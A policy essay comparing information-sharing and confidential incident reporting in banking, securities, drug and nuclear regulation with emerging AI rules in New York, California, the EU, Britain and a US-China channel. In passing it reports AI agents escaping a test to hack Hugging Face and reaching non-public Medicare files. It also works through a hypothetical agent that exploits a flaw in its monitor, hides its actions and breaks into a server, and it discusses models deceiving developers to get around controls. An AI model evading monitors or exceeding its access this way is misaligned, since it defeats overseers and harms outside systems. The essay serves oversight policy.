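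The members of a supervisory college usually sign a written agreement on what they will share and how they will protect it. Each host supervisor then assesses the risks of the local business, and the home supervisor combines these assessments with its own view of the group. Suppose a host finds that a subsidiary has lent most of its spare cash to the parent bank, while the home supervisor has been counting on that cash staying in the subsidiary for emergencies. Neither supervisor could see the problem alone, but once they share what they know, the college can plan a joint examination or agree on what to tell the bank.

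In the European Union, a supervisory college must try to reach a joint decision on how much capital a banking group and its subsidiaries need. If its members can't agree, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host supervisor decides for the subsidiaries it oversees, though the European Banking Authority can settle some disputes. Most colleges elsewhere can't bind their members.

Supervisory colleges became widespread after the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) replaced a 2010 version that the committee had promised to revise once supervisors had tried it. The changes suggest where colleges had struggled. The committee's draft, *Revised good practice principles for supervisory colleges* (2014), put more emphasis on sharing information continuously and on balancing an effective core group against the involvement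 of other host supervisors. In the final text, the committee also expected supervisors to commit enough resources to share information promptly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Revised principles for supervisory colleges published by the Basel Committee* (2014).

The 2014 text also distinguished colleges from crisis management groups, which plan how to wind up or rescue a very large bank. These groups include central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that would take over a failing bank. The Credit Suisse crisis in March 2023 seriously tested these groups. Later that year, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, found that Swiss, British and American authorities had cooperated well in the bank's core group but that communication with authorities outside it needed improvement. The Swiss government chose a takeover by UBS over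 the plan the group had prepared, so that plan remains untested.

### What a memorandum of understanding promises

Supervisors usually set the terms for sharing in a memorandum of understanding, which is rarely legally binding. The recipient may use the information only for agreed purposes, normally its own supervision of the company. It must ask the sender before passing anything on, even to another part of its own government. This requirement matters most when the recipient works closely with prosecutors or intelligence agencies.

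The recipient also promises to keep the information secret. EU law reinforces this promise by allowing bank supervisors to make such an arrangement with a foreign authority only if its secrecy rules are at least equivalent to their own. Comparing statutes is easier than judging how well an authority protects information in practice, since one with strict rules may still have poor computer security or a habit of leaking.

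If a court, a legislature or a journalist demands the information, the recipient must tell the sender and use whatever legal exemptions it has, though it can't guarantee that the information will stay confidential. US law lets banking agencies withhold what a foreign supervisor gave them if that supervisor states in writing that publication would break its own law, but they can't withhold it from Congress.

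The sender can refuse a request if answering it would break its law, harm its national interests or interfere with a criminal case. It can also send less to an authority that has leaked before. The risk of receiving less is probably the main reason supervisors keep non-binding promises, and it works best when they expect to need each other again.

### Securities, drugs and nuclear accidents

Since 2002, securities regulators have had a single agreement instead of hundreds of separate ones, a multilateral memorandum run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). About 130 authorities have signed it, and they use it to get bank, trading and ownership records for investigations. To join, an authority must show that its laws let it obtain and share these records, and several countries changed their secrecy laws to qualify. A signatory can't refuse a request just because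 the conduct under investigation is legal in its own country. Signatories made 56 requests in 2003 and several thousand a year by the late 2010s.

The FDA and European drug regulators trusted each other, but they took 14 years to move from their first confidentiality commitments to sharing unredacted inspection reports. The commitments they exchanged in 2003 let them share confidential information about drugs, but the FDA generally couldn't include trade secrets without the company's consent, so it had to remove manufacturing details from inspection reports before sending them to Europe. In 2012 Congress let the FDA share trade secrets from drug inspections with foreign governments that the agency certified as able to protect them. The FDA certified the EU in August 2017, which let European regulators read full reports and more easily rely on American inspections instead of repeating them.

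In nuclear power, governments share much less about companies. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 26, 1986 until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country that has an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border to immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected. The notice includes the time, place, assumed cause and likely spread. The affected countries can act on this information without knowing how the reactor works.

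Nuclear regulators share lessons from smaller events through a restricted database that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has arrangements with regulators in more than 40 countries to exchange research and operating experience. These exchanges can include a company's proprietary information if the recipient agrees to protect it.

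### A proposal to share New York's AI reports

AI reports will soon raise the same problems within the United States. From January 1, 2027, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a New York state office, and the largest must also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed passing such reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. One reason it gave was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents, mostly copies of an unreleased research model, got out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A state that watches only public releases would have had no warning about that model.

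New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) is the law that gives New York's office wide discretion to send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities". The office may first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The section doesn't require the recipient to promise anything. It exempts shared reports from New York's public records law but can't exempt them from another state's.

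Sharing AI reports between states through an existing platform would save money and avoid sending sensitive files by email. State financial regulators already share licensing and examination records through systems run by their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. Federal law preserves the confidentiality of material shared through their licensing system, but it refers to officials who oversee mortgages or other financial services. California's AI reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which oversees neither. The platform could therefore deliver a report securely to an office that might later have to make it public. A memorandum between the states would help limit how the receiving office uses a report and whom it shares it with, but it can't release a state agency from its duties under a public records law.

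### British and American model testers

The UK's AI Security Institute depends mostly on companies for its information. It has no legal power to make them share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In April 2024 the institute and its American counterpart signed a memorandum on joint testing and staff exchanges. The American body, part of the Commerce Department, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now called CAISSI. The two institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together later in 2024. Because the companies gave both institutes access, they could compare methods and results without sending each other a company's model.

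The US government can easily interrupt this, as it showed in September 2026. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the White House had asked the two companies not to give new models to the British institute until US officials had tested them. The institute did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

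American officials had a reasonable argument for reviewing models first, because a model that can break into computers might expose weaknesses in US systems. But other governments can't easily rely on the American review in place of their own. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the testing framework was confidential and that nobody had to publish the results or name the companies that took part.

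On October 12 Britain's AI minister announced that the institute would again test the latest models before release. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

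The next day Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their own institutes. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise to share information on risks and evaluation practices, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Sensitive reports may be sent through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to a copy of the announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Those channels are well protected, but they suit intelligence officials better than regulators who need to discuss a finding with the company.

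### The EU's secrecy rule

The EU has a clearer legal basis for sharing company secrets. Article 78 of its AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and the integrity of investigations. They may request only what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article also lets them exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, provided an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality, but it doesn't oblige those regulators to send anything back. The confidentiality condition resembles the equivalence test in banking, though "adequate" sounds somewhat looser than "equivalent".

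### The US-China incident channel

Governments can exchange warnings even if they don't trust each other with company secrets. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two countries were due to meet for the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

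In mid-November the channel was still under development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech, covered in Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), that the US and China were creating a direct line to notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their own models. They also intended to exchange good practice in testing. Trump and Xi met again in China that month, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

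The channel's usefulness depends on what each government knows. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither US nor Chinese companies currently supply the necessary information. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the voluntary accord that several signed in September sets no deadline for telling a regulator. China's government has broad power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident from its own soil, but a foreign government would not detect an AI failure that stayed inside a laboratory. It would probably notice an AI attack on its computers, though it might not know whose model was responsible.

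The arrangements differ mainly in how much they reveal about a company:

| Arrangement | What the authorities share | Company secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory colleges | Risk assessments and examination findings | Yes |
| IOSCO memorandum | Records for investigations | Yes, on request |
| FDA and EU regulators | Drug reviews and inspection reports | Yes, including trade secrets from inspections |
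| Nuclear early notification | Facts about an accident and its likely spread | Seldom needed |
| Narayan's proposal | Reports on AI incidents and internal use | Yes |
| UK and US testing institutes | Methods, staff and some test results | Mostly from the companies directly |
| UK and Canadian institutes | Methods and information on risks | Possibly, in sensitive reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Whatever a confidentiality arrangement allows | Yes, if protected |
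| US-China channel | Incident notices and testing practices | None in the plans announced |

### One New York report and four requests

Suppose in March 2027 an AI agent doing research inside a company finds a flaw in the software that monitors it, hides its actions and breaks into a server in Frankfurt. The company reports this to New York within the required 72 hours. The law requires only the date, a short statement of what happened, the reason it qualifies as a critical incident, and whether it involved internal use. The company also volunteers a technical annex on how the agent evaded the monitor and how much of the company's research it was doing.

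California has the simplest claim to the information, since the company probably has to report the incident there too. But California allows 15 days, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes, so New York could have the facts 12 days earlier. New York should send California the short statement immediately and ask the company to file the annex there itself, because California's secrecy rule covers reports that companies submit under California law and may not cover a copy from New York.

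In Washington, CAISI wants the annex to check whether other companies' monitors have the same flaw. This is perhaps the most valuable use of the report. However, federal freedom of information law gives incident accounts little protection from disclosure, and the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York could let the center's testers read the annex on a secure system without taking a copy, if the center first agrees in writing to use it only for testing. If the flaw threatens federal computers, New York should give the agencies that protect those computers whatever information they need to fix it.

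British officials want to know whether other models can use the same trick. The institute needs a description of the method, but not the company's name or the extent of its research automation. British law can protect information that another government supplied in confidence, but officials must weigh the public interest in releasing it. New York should therefore state its conditions in writing. A non-binding memorandum is safer than a binding agreement, which could raise a constitutional problem because US states need Congress's consent for agreements with foreign powers. After September's dispute, New York should also expect the federal government to object to sending details of a powerful model abroad.

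The EU's AI Office is the hardest case because it can fine the company. New York should tell it promptly that the incident reached a server in Germany. The AI Office can then use its own powers to demand the annex from the company, which would bring the annex under Article 78. If New York sent the annex itself and the AI Office used it to impose a fine, the next company would volunteer much less. The AI Office could fairly object that a company shouldn't escape a penalty by confessing to a friendlier regulator first, so New York should ask it only to gather its own evidence, not to ignore the incident.

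New York would need to negotiate these terms before an incident, because officials are unlikely to agree on four sets of them during an attack.

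## Confidential reports in AI law and in proposals for automated AI research

State officials can share only what AI developers send them, and so far the law requires developers to send fairly little. California has required confidential reports since January 2026, and New York will require them from January 2027. The European Union asks for more detail, but it is less clear how far its rules cover models that companies use only internally. Several proposals call for more reporting, especially on the automation of AI research.

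### California's quarterly summaries and incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started to. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

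Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff who need the information may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish the assessments themselves, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

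SB 53 doesn't specify what an assessment must contain or how detailed the summary must be. The developer must follow its own framework. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But the act doesn't give the office power to demand the full assessment or inspect the company. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to it.

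All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the office has to include only the same four facts as a New York report.

The definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers incidents that do harm, while the nuclear rules also cover many events that harmed nobody. If a thief copies a company's best model, the company doesn't have to report the theft unless it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that amendments limited some categories to incidents that do actual harm. The main exception to the harm requirement is a model that deceives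 its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

### New York's 72-hour rule

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's text, including the definition of a large developer and most of the definition of an incident. The biggest difference is the deadline. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but that legislative leaders negotiated the stricter version.

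Under the 36-hour rule, a bank can wait for a final conclusion before the deadline starts to run. The "reasonable belief" test doesn't let a developer do this if its engineers already have convincing evidence. But the test only speeds up reports of the same narrow set of incidents.

The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department is better suited to receive confidential filings than an emergency agency because it already examines companies and handles sensitive information about them. The office must approve any alternative to the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer can choose one itself. Large developers must also file a statement identifying the company and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier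 AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can write rules requiring additional reports, including information after an incident. The office could use this power to specify what a useful risk summary contains.

Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws and will publish yearly reports with anonymized information about incidents.

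### The EU's model reports

The EU's rules start at a lower threshold, usually 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American one, according to METR's (2026) comparison of the three sets of rules. Companies have had to comply since August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. The details are in a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that don't sign have to show it another way.

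A company that signs the code must give the AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the EU market. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe its security measures, and explain how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This comes closer to a report on AI research automation than anything in the American laws, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the risks that companies must assess. But because the report is due before release rather than before internal use, officials may receive it after the company has used the model internally for months. Delaney and colleagues point out that the AI Act isn't explicit about whether it covers internal use.

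The code's incident deadlines depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The shortest deadline makes sense for infrastructure disruptions because officials may still be able to limit the damage.

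### Bills in Congress

The federal government has tried to collect confidential AI reports before. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act to gather information privately from AI developers, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. That September the government proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finished it.

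Three relevant bills were pending when Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create federal requirements for periodic confidential summaries of internal-use risks, much like California's, and for incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further on research automation by requiring a developer to report on an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The developer would have to report the model even if it had caused no harm, so officials could learn of the ability before an accident. The third bill would protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

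### Quarterly filings on AI research automation

The advocacy group ARI, whose blueprint also includes standing teams of examiners, proposes separate filings on AI research automation. It argues that automation could speed up progress toward every other danger, perhaps faster than regulators can update their standards. It adds that people tend to oversee less of the research as AI does more of it, which makes reporting harder to set up later, and that most of the evidence on whether AI research will keep accelerating or stall is inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

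ARI takes its reporting schedule from US securities law. A public company files a 10-Q report after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. It also files an 8-K, usually within four business days of an important event, such as the departure of its chief executive. Under the blueprint, an AI developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and also within four business days of a material change.

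Securities filings are public, while ARI's would be mostly confidential. Investors, journalists and competitors check 10-Qs for problems, but only officials and any private firms they hired to examine the developer could check ARI's filings. The public would get summaries of one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight.

The filings would rely mainly on measures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that a company gives to autonomous work in each category of research and the share of AI outputs that a person examined. Companies could supplement these with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had replaced. This order of priority is sensible because an examiner can compare a compute figure with the company's logs, whereas an estimate of how many researchers an AI system is worth depends heavily on assumptions.

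A review rate can still mislead because it doesn't show how much time each review gets. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's training code in a week, and five engineers review 2,000 of them. The review rate is 20%, but each engineer has to read 80 changes a day, which leaves six minutes for each in an eight-hour day. ARI's test of meaningful oversight should catch this, because it covers whether people can properly assess the work given its volume and speed. It also covers whether people can and do intervene before the company uses the AI's work, and whether they have enough information to judge its safety.

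The four-day filing needs a clearer trigger. In the blueprint's main text, the four days start when the developer discovers a material change, but in its summary table they start when the change happens. Research automation usually increases gradually, so a change may not become material on any particular day. A regulator could solve this by setting a numerical threshold, such as requiring a developer to file whenever the autonomous share of its research computing, averaged over four weeks, has risen ten percentage points since its last filing.

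ARI would penalize a developer for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records, but not for errors it finds and corrects in good faith. A truthful disclosure alone would not bring a penalty, but it could lead to an examination or stricter reporting duties, or show that the developer had broken its own safety framework. Developers would therefore have some reason to describe bad news vaguely, though examiners could compare their descriptions with their records.

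The blueprint also says that Freedom of Information Act exemptions would protect trade secrets and proprietary information in the filings. If it means the existing exemptions, the statute should include its own secrecy rule, because those exemptions may not cover human-review rates, which resemble the workforce figures that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect.

### Who would see the figures

Fist and colleagues generally prefer publication. They want companies to publish how much computing power they spend on AI-designed experiments, how often people review each type of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They argue that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical facts, and that the public interest in a company's automation outweighs its commercial sensitivity. They would make exceptions for cutting-edge breakthroughs.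 Companies could choose whether to publish these figures, but the law would require developers to publish their risk management frameworks and the documents describing how their models should behave, and to report incidents to the government.

Outside researchers could check and use published figures, which is an advantage over ARI's approach. But a voluntary system would probably get the least information from a company that was automating quickly and wanted to hide it. ARI's system would collect figures from every covered developer, though few people would see them.

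Under the reporting standard that Delaney and colleagues wrote at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a developer would submit figures and a safety case, which is a structured explanation of why its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The case would cover whether the model, or a malicious employee, has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm. It would also include the strongest counterarguments and explain why any recommended evidence is missing. The developer would have 14 days to update the case if a new model or a serious incident undermined it. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that together made a big difference.

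The standard covers only internal systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released. This spares companies from writing reports about harmless tools, but it also lets a company stop updating the safety case for a dangerous internal system once it has released an equally dangerous model.

Charnock and colleagues would have developers answer a set of questions every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They would give priority to four subjects:

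- which worrying behaviors the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards it uses
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews

They also ask for the average share of the computing used to run models internally that went to models doing sensitive work, such as AI research, over the month before publication. Averaging would prevent the kind of last-minute change that Lehman made to its balance sheet, though a company that knew the publication date could still adjust its use of computing for the whole month.

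The four proposals would give different people access to similar information:

| Information | ARI | Fist and colleagues (IFP) | Delaney and colleagues (IAPS) | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for AI research automation | Regulator | Everyone, if the company agrees | Regulator; the public might see a summary | Regulator or trusted outsiders; the public sees a rough figure |
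| Human review of AI work | Regulator; perhaps a public summary | Everyone, if the company agrees | Regulator; the public might see a summary | Regulator or trusted outsiders see details; the public sees a summary |
| Safeguards for internal models | Examiners; the public sees the framework | Everyone sees the framework | Regulator; a public summary, except on safeguards against malicious employees | Regulator or trusted outsiders see details; the public sees a summary |
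| Safety incidents | Government | Government; everyone, if the company agrees | Regulator; the public might see a summary | Regulator or trusted outsiders; perhaps a public summary |

Exact compute figures are the best candidates for secrecy, at least for a few months, because they reveal the most about a company's strategy. Human-review rates reveal much less and would help outsiders judge whether people still control the research, so a regulator could publish them for each company.

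### The Medicare incident under each deadline

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it to the government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened.

The table below shows when notice would have been due under different rules. The nuclear, bank and drug rules don't apply to AI companies, so for those the table shows whether an equivalent rule for AI would cover the incident. The date ranges assume that OpenAI discovered the access between August 1 and August 31 and immediately understood what had happened.

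| Rule | What starts the clock | When notice would have been due | Would the incident qualify? | Was September 10 soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, eight-hour call | The event, or its discovery if later | August 1 to September 1 | Yes, if a safeguard failed | No |
| Nuclear, 60-day written report | Discovery | September 30 to October 30 | Yes, if a safeguard failed | Yes |
| Bank, 36 hours | The bank determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its services, or probably will | August 2 to September 2 | Probably not, since reading files need not disrupt anything | No |
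| Drug trial, 15 days | The company determines that it must report | August 16 to September 15 | Perhaps, as serious and unexpected harm | Only if the clock started on August 26 or later |
| California, 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | August 16 to September 15 | Probably not | Only if the clock started on August 26 or later |
| New York, 72 hours (from 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief | August 4 to September 3 | Probably not | No |
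| EU code, five days | Awareness that the model was involved | August 6 to September 5 | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No |

Under California and New York law, the incident would be reportable only if it led to death, injury or a catastrophe, or if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Finding a way into the files would not be enough. Fist and colleagues concluded that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

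The EU's deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the incident better, but the files were in Australia. If the agent also ran on a model that OpenAI had not put on the EU market, the company could argue that the code didn't apply.

The nuclear rule about matters that a plant reports to another government agency would be useful here. Under a similar AI rule, OpenAI would have had to tell its home regulator within hours of telling Australia, without first deciding whether the incident met a definition of harm. This would add little work, because companies would already be preparing a notice.

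The proposals for AI would treat the incident differently. The IAPS standard would require a new safety case within 14 days for a significant and unforeseen security incident. The developer would record less serious misbehavior in its regular reports. ARI would require a prompt incident report, but its four-day filing would not apply, because access to medical files doesn't change how much of the company's research is done by AI.

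None of these deadlines would have helped before August, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the access. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the access, and then 10 to 40 days to report it. A shorter deadline could reduce only the second delay. To address the first delay, an AI rule could require each report to state when the incident happened, when the company's logs first recorded it, and when somebody noticed it. A supervisor could then compare companies and examine those whose monitoring was slow.

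## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI differs from banking, nuclear power and drugs in eight ways that make confidential reporting harder. Slow detection is not one of them, since banks and nuclear plants can also overlook a problem for weeks, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Most of the differences only require designing the reporting system differently. The last, the government's own interests in AI, is more serious because it could make it risky for a company to be candid even under well-written rules.

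### AI developers need no license

US AI developers have no equivalent of a bank charter, reactor license or drug trial to lose if they mislead a regulator. California can fine them for a false filing, but even the maximum fine could cost a large developer less than revealing a problem that delays a valuable model.

But a law can impose duties on companies that don't hold a license. The NRC's rule on defects also binds unlicensed suppliers and their executives. An AI law could copy this and set fines as a share of revenue. A licensing agency can also make a company wait until it supplies missing evidence, and that power would be harder to replace.

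Two recent plans would give officials some of that power. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggested that until Congress acts, the government could buy only from developers that meet such a body's standards.

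Both conditions would have more influence on a company that wants customers than on one that wants to keep its best model for its own research. Thomas's full plan covers the second case by requiring internal models to pass safety tests too. The lack of a license therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it makes a power to pause internal use more important.

### Nobody agrees on how to measure AI risk

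Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with its assets, and nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to damage its core. AI has no equivalent number. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", partly because a model can change between one test and the next. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, researchers meant some tests to be challenging for years, but models master them within months. A developer can also pick the few tests that make its model look safe, much as Merck chose how to count deaths.

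Anthropic's reports on the risks of automated AI research show how hard this is even for a company that publishes its reasoning. Its February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

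Another dispute was over how much staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that progress would double only if productivity rose roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it had observed. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He guessed that a gain of about fivefold would be enough if it meant that people did their work five times faster. The same survey result could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on which estimate is right.

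Better access doesn't necessarily settle these questions. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a law had required a report when a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic and METR could have disagreed about whether one was due.

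Wills and others reply that this uncertainty favors flexible supervision, because a fixed rule needs a reliable number and an examiner can work without one. Karnofsky (2024) made a related argument about companies' own rules in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He thought AI risk management was too young to match the extensive assessments of nuclear power, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. He suggested that critics look less at the rigor of each version and more at how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the open questions. A supervisor could ask about both. Nguyen and colleagues would likewise certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day.

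The reply is mostly convincing, and agreed measures are less reliable than the objection assumes. The NRC's estimate of the risk at Davis-Besse was precise but left out the corrosion. Still, flexible supervision is weaker without good measures, because a supervisor who orders an expensive pause will struggle to defend it if the company's reading of the evidence is also reasonable. A developer should have to name the tests it will rely on before it runs them, to make selective reporting harder.

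### AI research can change within one reporting period

Drug sponsors wait 30 days before a first trial, and nuclear plants have 60 days to explain an event in writing. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If the share grew at a constant rate, it doubled about every 39 days or faster. At that rate, a company that began a 60-day report when the share was about 9% would have finished it when the share was 26%.

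These figures need some caution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the index, which it calls a prototype, from Slack messages and other internal records. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction with human supervision. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work has risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

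The index may also make gradual change look sudden. By August, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, so a modest improvement could move many tasks from one category to the next. The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the models are improving. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At the bottom of that range, a quarterly report would still be useful for most purposes.

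The best reply is that the older industries also make some reports quickly. Banks send regulators liquidity data every day, and nuclear plants report by phone. The longer deadlines mainly give people time to investigate a cause, and AI companies will need that time too. An AI supervisor could receive data automatically every day, along with prompt notice of any large change.

But a supervisor has to read the reports it receives. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. A supervisor could easily read those 50, but it would learn more by also randomly sampling the other flagged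 transcripts, because a fault in the automated review would show up there.

The speed of AI research is a good reason not to copy the 30-day and 60-day periods, and an even better reason not to put technical thresholds in a statute that takes years to amend. It is a poor reason to give up on reporting, because slower methods of oversight, such as lawsuits and public inquiries, would fall further behind the research.

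### The risk can come before any sale

A drug can't harm the general public until somebody sells or distributes it, so it makes sense for the strictest check to come before sale. An AI model can do damage inside a company even if it is never sold. A regulator that copied the FDA's approval process would apply its strictest check after some of the danger had passed.

Outsiders who study only released models can also misjudge how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the speedup at Anthropic from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies.

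This is a strong objection to copying drug approval, and to Hassabis's plan if it tests models only in the month before release. It hardly affects the comparison with banks or reactors, because their regulators monitor continuing operations and don't depend on a product launch. Even drug sponsors must file an IND long before they sell a drug. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that continuous monitoring can work for AI. It covered agents that four developers used internally from February 16 to March 16, whether or not the developers planned to release them.

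A regulator can therefore set its triggers by a model's access and by the calendar. But the company should not choose the reporting period after seeing the data. Anthropic estimated from one week in July that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but a company could, much as Lehman arranged its balance sheet for the end of each quarter.

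### The company may not know what happened

A company can't report an incident until it knows about it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A reporting deadline that started with OpenAI's finding would have begun a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

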